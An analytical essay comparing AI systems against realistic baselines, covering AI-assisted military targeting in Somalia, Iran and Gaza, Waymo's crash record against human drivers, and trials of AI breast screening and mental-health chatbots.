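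Critics then turned to the size of the bombs. In May 2024 Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs, and a UN human rights report that year examined six Israeli strikes with heavy munitions. The report accepted that guided bombs can hit a target very accurately, but objected that the wide effects of heavy bombs cannot be confined to a military target in a crowded area. Israel answered that a heavy bomb is often the only one that will work, and that the UN lacked the facts and the military expertise to judge.

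The Lieber Institute's article argues that a bomb's weight is a poor guide to the harm it will do. One type of 2,000-pound bomb has a hardened case and holds about 550 pounds of explosive. With a delayed fuse, it can bury itself before it explodes, which protects people in neighbouring buildings. American forces used it this way against Islamic State. A bomb that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but throws fragments further, so it is safer for people indoors and more dangerous for anyone in the street. A 250-pound-class guided bomb holds only 50 pounds of explosive, but it may not reach a tunnel.

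So Israel's critics and defenders now argue mostly about the choice of bomb and how crews use it. The fuse argument shows that a heavy bomb can do less harm than its weight suggests, but not that Israeli crews took that care in the strikes the UN examined. Checking this would require the fuse settings, aim points and pre-strike estimates of civilian deaths, which attackers rarely publish. The rules matter too. Bales and Mutschler write that Israel tolerated high levels of expected civilian harm in its strikes, and no choice of fuse or aim point can make up for a limit that allows many bystanders to die.

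## AI-assisted targeting and civilian deaths

Better guidance brings a bomb closer to the point its crew chose, even if they chose the wrong one. Targeting software affects the choice of target, so it might prevent mistakes such as the strike on the family's car in Kabul. It can also give a military more targets than its analysts would have found alone.

### The case that AI will spare civilians

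The US government argued in its 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks that AI could help commanders notice civilians, estimate the effects of an attack and avoid firing in haste. If a robot can go forward to examine a threat, for example, soldiers have less need to shoot first. Haste matters because emergency strikes for troops under fire caused most of the civilian deaths from air attacks in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007.

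Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known academic version of the argument since the late 2000s. He argues that a robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has confidently identified a target. He also argues that fear and anger don't distort its decisions, and that it can combine data from more sensors than a soldier could follow. His baseline is how soldiers actually behave. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. He did not claim that existing machines could do better, and he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could.

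Arkin's claim about information applies to Maven, since software can search more video and records than any team of analysts. His point about a robot's lack of fear does not, because Maven's users mostly sit far from the fighting and a person still approves each strike.

In public, the Pentagon talks mainly about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with one, according to the Arms Control Association. Officers can pick a target, choose a weapon and order the attack on a single screen. Faster work could leave more time to look for civilians, or let the same staff approve more strikes. Schuyler Moore,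 then Central Command's chief technology officer, described the second effect, saying that computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, had brought "more opportunities to target" (quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*).

Asked about civilian deaths in Somalia, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to "the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians in the case of war". If Maven deters wars, the baseline should include the people who would have died in them. Nobody has estimated that number, and Maven did not deter the war with Iran.

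### Somalia before and after Maven

The best public evidence on what happened after a military adopted such software comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Developers had first trained its image-recognition models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, and the military introduced them at Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces. Shabibi used Airwars records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The death counts are minimums, and the strikes include some that the United States has not acknowledged. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures:

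| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

The ratios for strikes and for deaths per strike multiply to give the ratio for total deaths: 2.4 times 1.3 is about 3.2. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide up the rise:

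$$\ln\frac{H_1}{H_0}=\ln\frac{N_1}{N_0}+\ln\frac{h_1}{h_0}\qquad 1.15 = 0.87+0.28$$

The increase in strikes accounts for 0.87 of the 1.15, or about three quarters. Other ways of dividing the 54 extra deaths give different shares. At the old rate of deaths per strike, the 89 additional strikes would have killed 35 people, or 64 per cent of the increase. At the new rate, they would have killed 46, or 85 per cent. By all three methods, most of the rise came from striking more often.

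The rise in deaths per strike is less certain than the rise in the number of strikes from 64 to 153, which chance can't plausibly explain. The proportions imply that about nine strikes harmed civilians before Maven and at least 31 did afterwards, with between two and three deaths per harmful strike in both periods. So a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, but those that did were about as deadly as before. With only nine cases in the earlier period, chance would produce a gap this wide between the two shares about a quarter of the time, even if the underlying risk had not changed.

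### What else changed in 2017

The looser rules came first, reportedly taking effect in March 2017. The Trump administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked what it described as a tripling of attacks to the relaxed targeting rules.

The dates make these causes hard to separate. About nine of the 24 months in the "before" period fall after the March change, so it already includes some strikes under the looser rules. If commanders took several months to make full use of those rules, much of the resulting increase would have appeared just after Maven arrived and would look like an effect of Maven.

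The military may also have chosen Somalia partly because mistakes there had fewer consequences for it. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If the Pentagon introduced the software where it already worried less about errors and planned to strike more, civilian deaths there would probably have risen even without it.

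It is unclear how much the analysts relied on the software. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Manson's book *Project Maven*. The models might have done better in Somalia, where their training footage came from. But analysts who found them unreliable may have ignored them. In that case, the software would have done little to increase or reduce harm.

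Shabibi acknowledges these problems and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to determine AI's role from enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He still concludes, fairly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. If Maven had halved the deaths per strike, something else must have multiplied them by about 2.6 in the same period to produce the observed rate. The looser rules might have done that, but anyone who credits Maven with such a benefit has to show it.

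### A study that could separate the causes

A proper test would need the Pentagon's records. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, says a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes (The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'*). But comparing the strikes that used AI with those that didn't would be a poor test even with perfect records. Commanders might use the software mainly for difficult targets, which would make it look dangerous, or for easy ones, which would make it look safe. The comparison would also miss any effect the software had on the number of strikes.

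Comparing whole units would be better. A military can't equip all its units at once, so it could draw lots to decide which ones get the software first. The units still waiting would be the baseline, provided that both groups followed the same rules and needed approval from the same rank. Researchers would count every strike and every civilian death in both groups, whether or not a strike used the software.

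Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of units each carry out 40 strikes and kill 16 civilians a year. The government then loosens the rules for both groups and gives the software to one of them.

| Invented example | Strikes | Civilians killed | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, before | 40 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Looser rules only | 80 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Looser rules and software | 120 | 48 | 0.4 |

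A critic could point out that deaths tripled in the group with the software, and the software's maker could reply that deaths per strike were a fifth lower than in the other group. Comparing the two groups shows that the looser rules added 24 deaths and the software added eight more, although it reduced deaths per strike. Whether the 40 extra strikes justified those eight deaths would depend on what the strikes achieved and whether they replaced raids or shelling that would also have killed people.

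The researchers would also need to see the targets that officers rejected. If officers with the software approved riskier targets than officers without it, the software would have weakened restraint even though both groups had the same written rules.

Such a study would need about 300 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from one harmful strike in seven to one in 14. By 3 December 2026, US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). The command stopped sharing its casualty estimates in 2025, so outsiders would have to count the deaths themselves. The war with Iran involved more than enough strikes but provides no comparison group, because Maven supported almost all of them, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign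 Policy in Focus.

A cheaper experiment could use old target files. Analysts would review a mix of ordinary targets and sites that later turned out to contain civilians, such as schools and clinics. Some analysts would use the software and others wouldn't, and all would work under realistic time limits. Researchers could then count how many of the civilian sites each group missed. This would measure errors without endangering anyone, but it wouldn't show how the software changes the number of strikes.

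### One vehicle near Barisha

The strike near Barisha during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi is one of the few cases in which outsiders know what the software contributed. The software detected the farm labourers' vehicle after human observers had missed it.

This would count as a success on a test of detection accuracy, because there was a vehicle there. But recognising a vehicle doesn't reveal who is in it or where they are going. Since the attack was almost certainly an added use, the full harm counts against the system.

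The commander had to consider that fighters coming to defend al-Baghdadi could have arrived in a similar vehicle, and that failing to notice them could have led to American deaths. The alert's value therefore depended on what the commander did next. For example, a crew might have followed the vehicle for another minute to see whether it turned towards the compound.

We can't tell from the Barisha strike whether Maven's detections cause more deaths than they prevent. If an alert about a family's car leads a crew to hold fire, there is no wreck for a reporter to visit and usually no public record. Harmful detections are easier to find, although Maven's part in this strike became public only years later, in Manson's 2026 book. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review it opened after an NPR investigation. A count based on official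 findings would therefore record no civilian harm from this strike.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Some early counts exceeded 170, and a UN mission later reported 157 deaths. Even if none of the roughly 13,500 other American strikes had killed a civilian, this attack would put the average above one death per hundred strikes.

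The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian paramilitary force (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website, but American targeting records still listed the location as military.

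The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials have described the findings to journalists. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the school. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. During the war, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. These details appear in a Chinese account of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which also includes Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or identifying gaps in intelligence.

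That reply is hard to reconcile with the company's sales pitch. Palantir's engineers advertise a check that searches for schools near a proposed target, but the check can only be as accurate as its records. A customer could reasonably assume that a product marketed as protecting civilians would warn them about an old record, and the investigators found that some staff did.

CNN's sources described a different failure. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did alert staff to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system and the staff who trusted Maven were looking at another. Better software would help if nobody had received a warning, but not if officials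 had decided to skip the checks.

### Would people have made the same mistake without AI?

American officials initially attributed the error to ordinary human mistakes in wartime, telling The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials. The compound was probably on a list of targets that Central Command had built over decades, and human analysts had failed to update the entry.

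People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets contained the embassy's correct location. At Minab, analysts had almost seven years after the 2019 note to correct the record, without the time pressure of a war. So the school would probably have been on the target list even if the Pentagon had not bought Maven.

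But not every target on a list is struck on the first day. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American officials told The New York Times that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest, so it is unclear how much of the choosing the software did. Either way, planners had many targets to review. Suppose 50 reviewers each work ten hours. They can spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only half an hour on each of 1,000. Reviewers with five hours might have opened a recent satellite image and seen the football pitch.

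*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that investigators also listed compressed timelines among the causes. A slower campaign might therefore have spared the school, either because a reviewer caught the error or because planners never reached that entry. It might also have given Iranian forces more time to attack, and an evaluation would have to include any resulting deaths.

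Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. His claim applies to software that someone has set up to make those checks. In Minab, by his account, reviewers would have requested a computer comparison only if they had first noticed something odd, and he could not establish whether anyone did. His argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to run the comparison on every target, but it is weak evidence that Maven, as the Pentagon used it, made the war safer for civilians.

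The comparison also depends on which staff the AI is supposed to have helped. By the time the war began, the administration had ended its civilian-protection programme. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An AI assistant may be better than an almost empty office, but the decision to shrink the office should be judged against the staff it had before. The region that dismissed its nurses had the same problem.

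David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). He is probably right, but a person would have made the final decision without Maven too. The comparison depends on what that person had seen and how long they had to check it. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

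### Target lists in Gaza

Israel built its systems for Gaza to produce large numbers of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's military until January 2023, said that its analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year. In the 2021 war, he said, a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked about half of them.

Habsora mostly suggested buildings as targets, while another system, Lavender, rated people. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said that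 the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses a fictional case to show why reviewers may approve such ratings. Software scores a man named Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of an enemy army, just enough to classify him as a member. The score draws on his social media contacts, phone calls and movements past a base. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, some of it machine-translated from a dialect she can't read. She skips the rest and confirms the rating. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Because the case is fictional, it doesn't show how often this error happens.

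A 10 per cent error rate might be no worse than that of human analysts, for whom nobody has published a comparable figure. But at that rate, a list of 1,000 names made by hand would wrongly mark 100 people, while a list of 37,000 would wrongly mark 3,700. For most of the additional names, the baseline would be no strike on that person, at least until an analyst got round to them.

Israel's defenders can reply that the army would have fought in Gaza anyway, and that with fewer identified targets it would have used more artillery or sent in troops behind heavier bombing. This argument is more convincing for a strike on a rocket launcher about to fire than for a strike on a man at home with his family, and the officers said many of the strikes hit homes. Israel's defenders would need to show that those strikes replaced something worse.

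Commanders, not the software, set the limit on civilian deaths, and they reportedly raised it at the start of the same war. In Gaza, as in Somalia, limits loosened and the number of targets grew around the same time, so we can't tell from the total number of deaths how much each change contributed.

The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and says that analysts must examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm before a strike. It also says that people make the final decisions, which is compatible with the officers' account, since a person who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision. The dispute is about how carefully reviewers checked the names, and the most useful evidence would be how many they rejected and why.

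## Driverless cars and health AI

There is much better public data on driverless cars than on Lavender, for which nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many names analysts rejected. American companies must report driverless-car crashes to the federal road-safety agency, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash.

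### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those places. The first and last rows of the table show the company's crash rates multiplied by its mileage.

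| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |
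| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. If the human figures are exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in injury crashes is about 79 to 85 per cent. The interval for serious crashes is wider, at about 85 to 99 per cent, because Waymo has had only three such crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company's researchers, reports much the same at 56.7 million miles. It puts the fall in injury crashes at intersections at 96 per cent, with an interval of 87 to 99.

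Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because other drivers cause most of them. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. Waymo's overall rate of crashes that would probably have been reported to the police was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

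### Building the human benchmark

These percentages depend on how often human drivers crash, which is hard to establish. Waymo starts with police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars use most, since dense areas have more crashes. It then adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, according to a government study.

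That last step multiplies the police figure by about 1.47. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. The company does not make this correction for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag inflates.

The area covered can matter even more. Teoh and colleagues count 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, while Waymo counts 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from the difference in area, because IIHS averages the whole urban area and Waymo concentrates on the streets its cars use. IIHS also counts fewer of Waymo's own crashes, since it leaves out those an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported. IIHS estimates that Waymo's cars have 76 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers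 in San Francisco, while Waymo estimates 90 per cent. The IIHS estimate for crashes of all kinds there is only 35 per cent fewer.

Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints a company post on two studies that try to fix this. Human drivers crash two to six times as often between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average, and the share of driving done overnight is four times as large for Waymo as for people. An all-day average therefore probably understates how well Waymo's cars do. When the researchers matched place, day and hour over 127 million miles, they estimated that Waymo had been in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, with 53 per cent of the reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

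Human drivers also have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to the same post. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, have compiled separate benchmarks for the two road types. If Waymo moved much of its driving onto freeways and kept the old benchmark, its cars would seem to improve even if the software stayed the same.

Companies and human drivers also differ in which crashes they report. Until 2025, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues read 736 company reports and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22 per cent of them. Tow counts are also hard to compare. Jang (2026), in *Where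 ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang compared crash reports from all driverless-car companies with a national sample of human crashes, and found that 28 per cent of the driverless crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of the human ones. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent. That is a good answer on crash rates, but private cars almost never travel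 empty, so some of Waymo's empty miles may be extra traffic.

### Sober drivers, newer cars and buses

The average driver is a low standard for a driverless car. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober".

Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. To match Waymo, they would need 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average by Waymo's figures, or 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes by IIHS's figures. If they crashed half as often as average (an invented figure), Waymo would have 64 per cent fewer injury crashes than they did by its own figures, and 37 per cent fewer reportable crashes by IIHS's.

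Waymo has also run simulations against a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, the model driver avoided about 63 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software 75 per cent, according to results the company published in 2022. The software therefore had about a third fewer collisions than the model driver, a much smaller advantage than 82 per cent. Real people don't drive like the model driver, but its driving is closer than theirs to what a court might expect.

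Drivers of newer cars, which often have automatic braking, are another possible baseline. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. This implies that the newer cars had about 20 per cent fewer injury claims than average, so using them as the baseline changes the result very little.

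Public transport is a much harder baseline to beat. According to the National Safety Council, an American safety charity, people in cars are dozens of times more likely to die per mile than people on buses. The comparison is even worse for a single ride, because the bus still runs when a passenger leaves it for a robotaxi, so the switch prevents no crash and puts another car on the street.

### Two tests in British law

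American federal law sets no minimum driving skill for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, and the road-safety agency can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Waymo decides for itself when its software is ready, and says its crash statistics aren't meant to determine what is safe enough.

Britain, where Waymo plans to operate in London, has gone further. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would have been without those cars.

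The careful-driver test sets a required standard, which doesn't fall because some people drive drunk. The test for the roads as a whole compares total harm with what it would have been without the driverless cars. A car 20 per cent safer than average could pass the roads test but fail the careful-driver test, and Britain would then be turning away a car that would save lives. A very careful fleet could still fail the roads test if it added enough traffic.

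### Does a robotaxi add travel?

In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. It got this number by subtracting 182 crashes from 1,023. The claim holds only if every Waymo mile replaced one that an average person would have driven.

The company argues on its safety page that its cars would have to increase total traffic by more than 80 per cent to cause a net rise in crashes. This misapplies the break-even condition. An 82 per cent fall in crashes per mile is a factor of about 5.6, so if Waymo had replaced all human driving, its cars could cover 5.6 times the old mileage before crashes rose. But Waymo does a tiny part of American driving, so a far smaller rise in total traffic could cancel its benefit. The net effect depends on the share of Waymo's own miles that replaced human ones, and crashes rise if that share is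 below about 18 per cent.

| Share of Waymo's miles that replaced average human driving | Human injury crashes avoided | Waymo's injury crashes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,023 | 182 | 841 fewer |
| 75% | 767 | 182 | 585 fewer |
| 55% | 563 | 182 | 381 fewer |
| 18% | 184 | 182 | about zero |
| 0% | 0 | 182 | 182 more |

Waymo describes its service as comparable to ordinary ride-hailing, so studies of Uber and Lyft are a reasonable guide to the share of its miles that replace human driving. Henao and Marshall (2019) studied rides that Henao drove around Denver, asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled. They estimated that ride-hailing led to about 83 per cent more driving than there would have been without it, partly because of empty miles and partly because some passengers would have walked or taken a bus. If Waymo's effect were the same, about 55 per cent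 of its miles would have replaced human driving, and it would have prevented roughly 380 injury crashes, which is less than half the advertised number but still a large benefit.

People might travel further still if they owned a driverless car. To simulate this, Harb and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week, and their cars covered 83 per cent more miles. Even with that much extra driving, injury crashes would still be about two-thirds lower at Waymo's crash rate. But the sample was tiny, and people may run extra errands during a free week that they would not keep running for years.

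Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce traffic, and it has begun rewarding passengers in the San Francisco area who connect their rides with public transport. Since September, teenagers in Nashville have been able to ride alone, and one told the company he liked getting home from a concert without bothering his parents. His ride replaced a trip by his parents if they would otherwise have fetched him, but it was an added trip if he would have stayed at home. Added trips can be valuable, especially for blind people, who can't drive.

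### The cost of waiting

Road deaths continue while engineers improve driverless-car software. Kalra and Groves (2017), at the American research organisation RAND, modelled what happens if regulators allow driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, or wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Waymo cites the study in reply to people who want to wait for a perfect car.

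The argument works only if the public keeps accepting the cars after bad crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's programme closed after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that General Motors' Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A car that is only slightly safer than average will have many such crashes. If those crashes delay better cars by years, early release may cause more deaths than it prevents. Human-driven cars also improve in the meantime, so the baseline should improve with them.

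Waymo's cars are far more than 10 per cent safer, so the case for holding them back is weaker than it would be for the cars RAND imagined. But the evidence covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison. It is also too limited to show much about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

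### One radiologist, two, or none

Health researchers can often decide at random who gets the new system, which nobody has done for cars or weapons. In the AI group of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each breast scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the others, with the software marking suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, as is usual in Sweden.

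Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists caught 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference. Earlier results had shown that AI cut reading work by 44 per cent.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Another 82 and 93, respectively, appeared between screenings. So the software helped to find 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have turned up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have made the woman ill, and finding those does harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

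For Sweden, this is strong evidence that AI can take over much of the second reader's work without missing more cancers. It is less informative for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, because no group in the trial had its scans read that way. AI might help a lone radiologist more than it helped a pair, since nobody else would catch an oversight. But most of the labour saving came from dropping the second reader, which a country with one reader per scan cannot do. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial provides no direct evidence for using the software alone.

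In a country without radiologists, the baseline for AI is no screening, so even mediocre software could find many cancers. The country would also need X-ray machines and biopsies to diagnose women, and surgeons to treat them, since a diagnosis doesn't help a woman who can't get treatment.

### Chatbots and the waiting list

The comparison group matters even more in trials of mental-health chatbots. Suppose depression scores fall over two months by 2 points for people on a waiting list, 5 for people who get usual care such as a family doctor and tablets, 6 for chatbot users and 9 for people who see a therapist. The chatbot is then 4 points better than waiting, 1 point better than usual care and 3 points worse than a therapist.

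Heinz and colleagues (2025) compared Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, with a waiting list in a trial of 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depressed users' symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, far more than those of similar people on the waiting list. This is good evidence for using Therabot where people would otherwise get no treatment. But staff watched the conversations, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct the chatbot, so a company that sold a similar chatbot without the staff could not rely on the result.

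In an earlier trial, the comparison group received some help. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 students either a chatbot called Woebot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more among the chatbot users, but anxiety had fallen by similar amounts in both groups. If the researchers had put the comparison group on a waiting list instead, they might have attributed all of the fall in anxiety to the chatbot.

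Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot with human therapists, a harder baseline, among 104 Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders. Anxiety scores fell by 45 to 50 per cent with a therapist and by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot. The chatbot may still be much better than nothing for a woman in a war zone who can't reach a therapist, but the trial had no untreated group to test this.

The overall effect therefore depends on what users would have done otherwise. With the invented scores above, someone who would have been left waiting gains 4 points from the chatbot, and someone who gives up a therapist for it loses 3. The chatbot helps on average if fewer than about 57 per cent of its users would have seen a therapist. Even then, those who gave up a therapist are worse off.

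There is little evidence on whether people who use health chatbots would otherwise have gone without human care. Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to the English health service's talking therapies. Referrals rose by 15 per cent at services that used it and by 6 per cent at similar services that didn't, with especially large rises among ethnic minorities. The chatbot reached people who had been going without care, but it passed them on to human therapists, whereas general chatbots continue the conversation themselves. McBain and colleagues (2025) found that about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a general chatbot for mental-health advice, but a survey of use can't show whether they would otherwise have spoken to a counsellor. A health service could find out by offering a chatbot to a random half of the people waiting for therapy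 and recording how many in each half later turned down their place.

### How far the weapons record is a guide

Passengers choose to order a robotaxi and patients choose to open a chatbot, so an added use usually benefits someone who wanted it. People near a military target have no say in a commander's decision to strike. The extra strikes in Somalia therefore need a much stronger defence than extra taxi rides in Phoenix. The contrast is weaker for a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, and for a teenager in distress who may not understand what a chatbot can't do.

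The people harmed also have different amounts of power. Civilians killed in Minab or Mosul couldn't vote out the government that bombed them, and few of their relatives could expect to win a case in court. Passengers and pedestrians live in the same cities as the regulators and juries who can punish a car company. One woman's injury in San Francisco was enough to end Cruise's driverless service, whereas the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school seven months after the strike. Car companies are therefore likely to show restraint for longer than militaries. A patient who uses a chatbot bears most of the risk herself, but she may never learn that its advice was bad.

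Driverless cars differ most from weapons in how easily outsiders can check the counts of harm. Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports, so outsiders can repeat its calculations, and the human benchmark comes from police records that the company doesn't control. The Pentagon classifies the equivalent information about weapons. Chatbots are more like weapons in this respect. If a user gives up on treatment or takes her own life, others may never connect it with her conversation with the chatbot, and only the company knows how many similar conversations there were.

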